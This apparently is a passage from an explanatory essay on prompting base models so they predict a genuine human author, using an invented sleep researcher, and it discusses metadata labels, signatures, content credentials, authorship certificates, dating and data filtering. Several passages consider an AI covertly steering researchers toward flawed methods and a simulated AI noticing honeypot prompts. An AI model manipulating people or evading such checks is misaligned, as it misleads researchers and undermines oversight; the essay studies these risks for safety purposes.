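A web address or date that the developer attached to every training document is harder to dismiss than one that appears only in the text. Hubinger and colleagues advise developers to commit openly to using only genuine labels in training. An invented label in a user's prompt could still work if the model learned to predict only its training data. If it learned to predict any text resembling that data, including prompts, its predictions could account for false labels.

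A label is useful only to the extent that it was reliable in training. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested a related idea in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter base model. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned the model on statements linking each alias to a person, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Every statement carried one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other never did.

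The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new statements, each with one of the two tags, without questions or answers. The model relied more on the statements whose tag had been reliable before. The difference was small, but it was greater in larger models and when the tags were a more dependable guide. The experiment suggests that a model can learn how much to rely on a source from that source's record, but it is only indirect evidence about labels in a prompt because it measured what a model absorbs from further training.

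*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model whose developers put a readable label before each training text, giving the text's content type, language, domain and source. The fields it lists don't include an author or a date.

Training on labels can make a model perform worse when the prompt lacks one. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this with artificial grammars. Given short prompts, models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties than models trained without them, but they caught up when the prompts were longer. If a developer trained a base model on labels, a bare line with Marsh's name may work worse than it would in an ordinary model. A label in the same format or a longer prompt should help.

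Even a genuine label remains an observation. Marsh could have posted an AI's work on the University of Northwick's website herself.

### Signatures and content credentials

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest adding cryptographically signed testimonials. To sign a text, the holder of a private key computes a number from the key and the text. Anyone with the matching public key can check the number, and the check fails if somebody has changed even one letter.

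A base model may not perform this check while it predicts the next token. If it doesn't, a random string of the right length works as well as a real signature, for both the user and a forger. If it does, a made-up signature will count against the byline. A real signature is also hard to get, because the model hasn't written the note yet. A colleague could sign a general statement of support for Marsh, but not the note itself.

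A valid signature would still identify only the key holder, and Marsh can sign a text that an AI composed. The same limit applies to content credentials, the main standard for recording where a digital file came from. C2PA (2025), the coalition that maintains the standard, describes a credential as a signed record of a file's history, tied to that exact file. Every record must list actions such as creating or editing the file. Software can confirm that nobody has altered the file or the record and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, but it cannot confirm that the record is true.

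*Identity Assertion* (2024), a companion specification, explains that the signature comes from the company whose software or hardware produced the record, so the signer is often not the writer. The specification also lets a person prove that they control a digital identity and state their role. But if Marsh pasted an AI's draft into a word processor and recorded herself as its author, her credential could pass every check.

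Text is also an awkward format for credentials. According to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software project's page, version 2.4 of the C2PA standard allows credentials as invisible characters, as a block of comments, or in the code of a web page. C2PA acknowledges that platforms that don't support credentials may routinely remove or corrupt them. Programs that prepare training data could easily do the same, so a base model may have seen very few intact credentials.

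The timestamp in a credential could be more useful, because it proves that a file existed by a certain date. A developer could use timestamps to pick out text from before AI systems could write well, but few content credentials are that old.

### Human-authorship certificates

These certificates do concern who wrote the text, but they depend on the author's word. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* describes the American scheme as it stands in 2026. Authors verify their identity and sign an agreement that AI generated no more than a trivial amount of a book's text. Each book gets a registration number, and readers can search a public database. The Guild doesn't test the books, because it knows of no truly reliable test. It threatens legal action over false claims, which gives authors a reason to be honest that a byline alone does not.

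The Guild allows spell checkers, and AI brainstorming at a very high level, but not AI that rewrites whole sentences. The Society of Authors runs a British version of the certification, which also relies on a signed declaration. Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* says the British scheme lets authors use AI for brainstorming and research. A certified book can therefore contain ideas that an AI suggested and a human put into words.

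Such a certificate might do more harm than good on Marsh's note. The American scheme covers only books, so the mark would be out of place. The mark is also still rare, so a model has little evidence from which to learn how reliable it is. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* reported 5,000 certified titles by over 3,000 authors when the Guild opened the scheme to non-members.

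The mark also dates a page to 2025 or later, when AI ghostwriting was already common. The American scheme accepts older books, but Edwards (2026) explains in *Proud to be a Human Author* that the British terms exclude his books first published before 2020. An AI is least likely to have written those books.

### Early dates and dead authors

An early date rules out AI ghostwriting better than a certificate does. The frame for Marsh's note is dated 14 March 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release. In the worked example, which dated the note to 2026, AI ghostwriting accounted for nine-tenths of the prior probability that somebody other than Marsh wrote it. If the earlier date rules out AI ghostwriting, the odds that Marsh wrote the note rise from 19:1 to 190:1.

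The date raises the probability that Marsh wrote the extraordinary note only from 1% to about 2%, because impersonation remains a far better explanation. An impersonator can put any date on a page, as the backdated papers on Zenodo show.

Leaving out the date is risky too. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimated the year that each of 13 models treats as the present from the verb tenses it associates with different years. On average, the estimates were within a year of the end of the models' training data. A model may therefore continue an undated note as if Marsh had written it recently.

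The text also has to fit its date. If a note dated 2019 cites an experiment from 2023, the date is false. Smaller slips add up, so two phrases that are each 20 times as common in backdated forgeries as in genuine notes would reduce the odds that a note is genuine from 190:1 to about 1:2. The model may introduce such slips. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) cites Underwood and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that neither prompting nor fine-tuning removes anachronism.

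An author who died before capable AI existed offers the same protection, as long as the page has a date within the author's lifetime. Bertrand Russell died in 1970, so no AI ghostwrote an essay he published in 1925. A new essay published under his name in 2024 would have the opposite effect, because only an editor of his papers, an impersonator or an AI could have produced it.

A developer can go further and train a model only on old text. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the risk of a hidden AI author then depends on how likely such an AI seemed in the past. This makes the training set much smaller. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives 80 billion tokens for Ranke-4B, a family of models whose data end between 1913 and 1946, and 54 billion for TypewriterLM, whose data end before 1913. Trinity-Large-TrueBase was trained on nearly 200 times as many tokens as TypewriterLM.

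Such models also do worse on later subjects. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that TypewriterLM needed 1.235 bits per byte to encode text from before its cutoff and 30% more, 1.604, for later text, although the later text may also have been harder to predict regardless of the cutoff.

Giving a modern model a prompt about the past avoids that drawback, but its training data then include what happened afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a page about a nuclear war in 2020. A model trained on data up to 2022 has plenty of evidence that no such war happened, so it might infer that the page is fiction or that a hidden AI had manipulated the past. An ordinary note by Marsh from 2019 would conflict with almost nothing in the training data, but a 2019 note that explained why animals sleep would conflict with every later paper in the field that failed to mention it.

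### Asking for less

A user who can't make a remarkable note believable can ask for a less remarkable one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing possible prompts from most to least likely, measuring how the output improves along the list, and stopping when it no longer improves.

For Marsh, the list might run from a research note to an invited review, a prize lecture and a complete theory of sleep. The user would generate perhaps 50 texts from each prompt and have sleep researchers mark them without seeing the prompts. If the average marks out of ten were 5.0, 6.1, 6.2 and 6.0, the user should choose the invited review, because the prize lecture would add only 0.1 and make the byline less believable.

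The user can't tell from the marks alone when the inferred author changes, since a manipulative AI's text might also earn high marks. The user should therefore also test the inferred author at each step.

Splitting a large question into smaller ones can keep each request modest. Marsh could plausibly have written separate notes on naps and word lists, naps and motor skills, and naps in old age. Hubinger and colleagues recommend giving such parts separate prompts that run side by side, so that no prompt needs an explanation of where a large body of finished work came from. This works only for questions that divide neatly, not for a theory that needs ten years of consecutive thought.

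Hubinger and colleagues expect careful prompts to raise the level of work a user can safely request, from that of a typical human to the best that any human or group of humans could produce. But requesting anything beyond that essentially guarantees that the model will predict an AI author.

### Training a model to predict only humans

Developers could instead remove AI-written text from the training data. The model would still learn from human writing that AI systems exist, but it would never train on their output. Hubinger and colleagues see some hope that it would then learn never to predict an AI author, no matter how good the text is.

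The filter would have to be almost perfect, because a model trained on even some AI text would have no reason to learn such a rule. Suppose AI wrote 5% of a million articles, and a detector catches 90% of those without flagging any human ones. That leaves 5,000 AI articles among 955,000, or about 0.5%. This roughly tenfold reduction would help with ordinary ghostwriting. But the remaining AI articles would be the ones that look most human, so the model might learn to associate human bylines with well-disguised AI text. Developers also can't control exactly what rule a model learns from the filtered data.

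Another objection, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as perhaps fatal, is that an AI could manipulate humans into writing what it wants. Suppose an AI persuades Marsh, over many conversations, that a flawed method is sound, and she recommends it in a note she writes herself. No detector would flag her prose, and her byline would be accurate. A model that predicted her perfectly would recommend the flawed method too.

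This requires an AI that is both able and willing to steer researchers, but a milder form of the problem can arise without one. A researcher who asks a chatbot for ideas and explains them in her own words also produces human text that contains an AI's thinking, and a filter that detects AI prose will let it through.

### Why more detail can backfire

The three journal reports helped because the example assumed that they were certain to appear if Marsh had written the note. Most genuine notes get less attention. Here is the same calculation with lower probabilities that each journal would report a genuine note:

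| Probability of each report if the note is genuine | One report multiplies the odds by | Three reports multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

In the last row, Marsh is less likely to be the author with three reports than with none. A genuine note could be missing any of the reports, but the forger in this example always supplies all three. The spoofing limit follows from the same arithmetic.

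Descriptions of the wider world involve the same trade-off. Hubinger and colleagues consider prompts in which AI progress has stalled because a disaster destroyed the chip factories, or because a nuclear war set civilisation back but left enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. Such events make an AI author less likely, but including them helps only if the model already assigns them a fairly high probability.

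*Conditioning Generative Models* recommends giving as little detail as possible in honeypot prompts, where a simulated AI might notice that something is wrong. The same reasoning applies to author prompts. A user who makes up details may get them wrong, for instance by inventing a grant number in a format the funder never used. If the prompt omits those details, the model fills in probable ones.

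Details are worth including if they are normal on a genuine note and of little use to a forger. A good example is an admission that the evidence is limited, since someone falsely using Marsh's name to impress people has no reason to admit this.

### A revised prompt

This version asks for an ordinary note. The user replaces the lines in parentheses with the full text of three genuine notes.

```
SLEEP LABORATORY, UNIVERSITY OF NORTHWICK
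Research Notes

(No. 13, with its title, byline and date)
(No. 14, with its title, byline and date)
(No. 15, with its title, byline and date)

No. 16
Do afternoon naps protect word lists from forgetting?
Helen Marsh
14 March 2019

This note compares four published experiments. All of them
were small, and I have no new data.

1. What the experiments measured
```

| Line | Why it is there |
|---|---|
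| Laboratory | It shows which Helen Marsh is meant. |
| "Research Notes" | It suggests a routine series, so the model has no breakthrough to explain. |
| Notes 13 to 15 | They contain many small habits that a forger would have to copy, and they cover different subjects. |
| "No. 16" | It makes another item in the same series the likely continuation. The user should pick a number and date that none of her real notes has. |
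| Title | It asks a question that Marsh could discuss in a few pages, and doesn't promise an answer. |
| Byline | It has the same form as in the earlier notes, with no prizes or titles added. |
| Date | It comes before AI could have ghostwritten the note, but well within the period that the training data cover. |
| Opening sentences | They limit the note to work that Marsh could do at her desk, and they admit a weakness. |
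| Numbered heading | It starts the body text. |

The user wrote only the opening sentences, about 20 tokens. If each token favours the user's style over Marsh's by 0.02 nats, together they lower the odds that Marsh is the author by about a third. The user could avoid this by reusing an opening from one of Marsh's genuine notes and changing only the subject.

The prompt contains no endorsements, signatures, certificates or later citations, because a note like this would not normally have them. A source label belongs above the first line only if the developer used such labels in training.

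A user who needs the note to discuss experiments from after March 2019 could change the date to 2026, but in the worked example this would lower the odds on Marsh back to 19:1.
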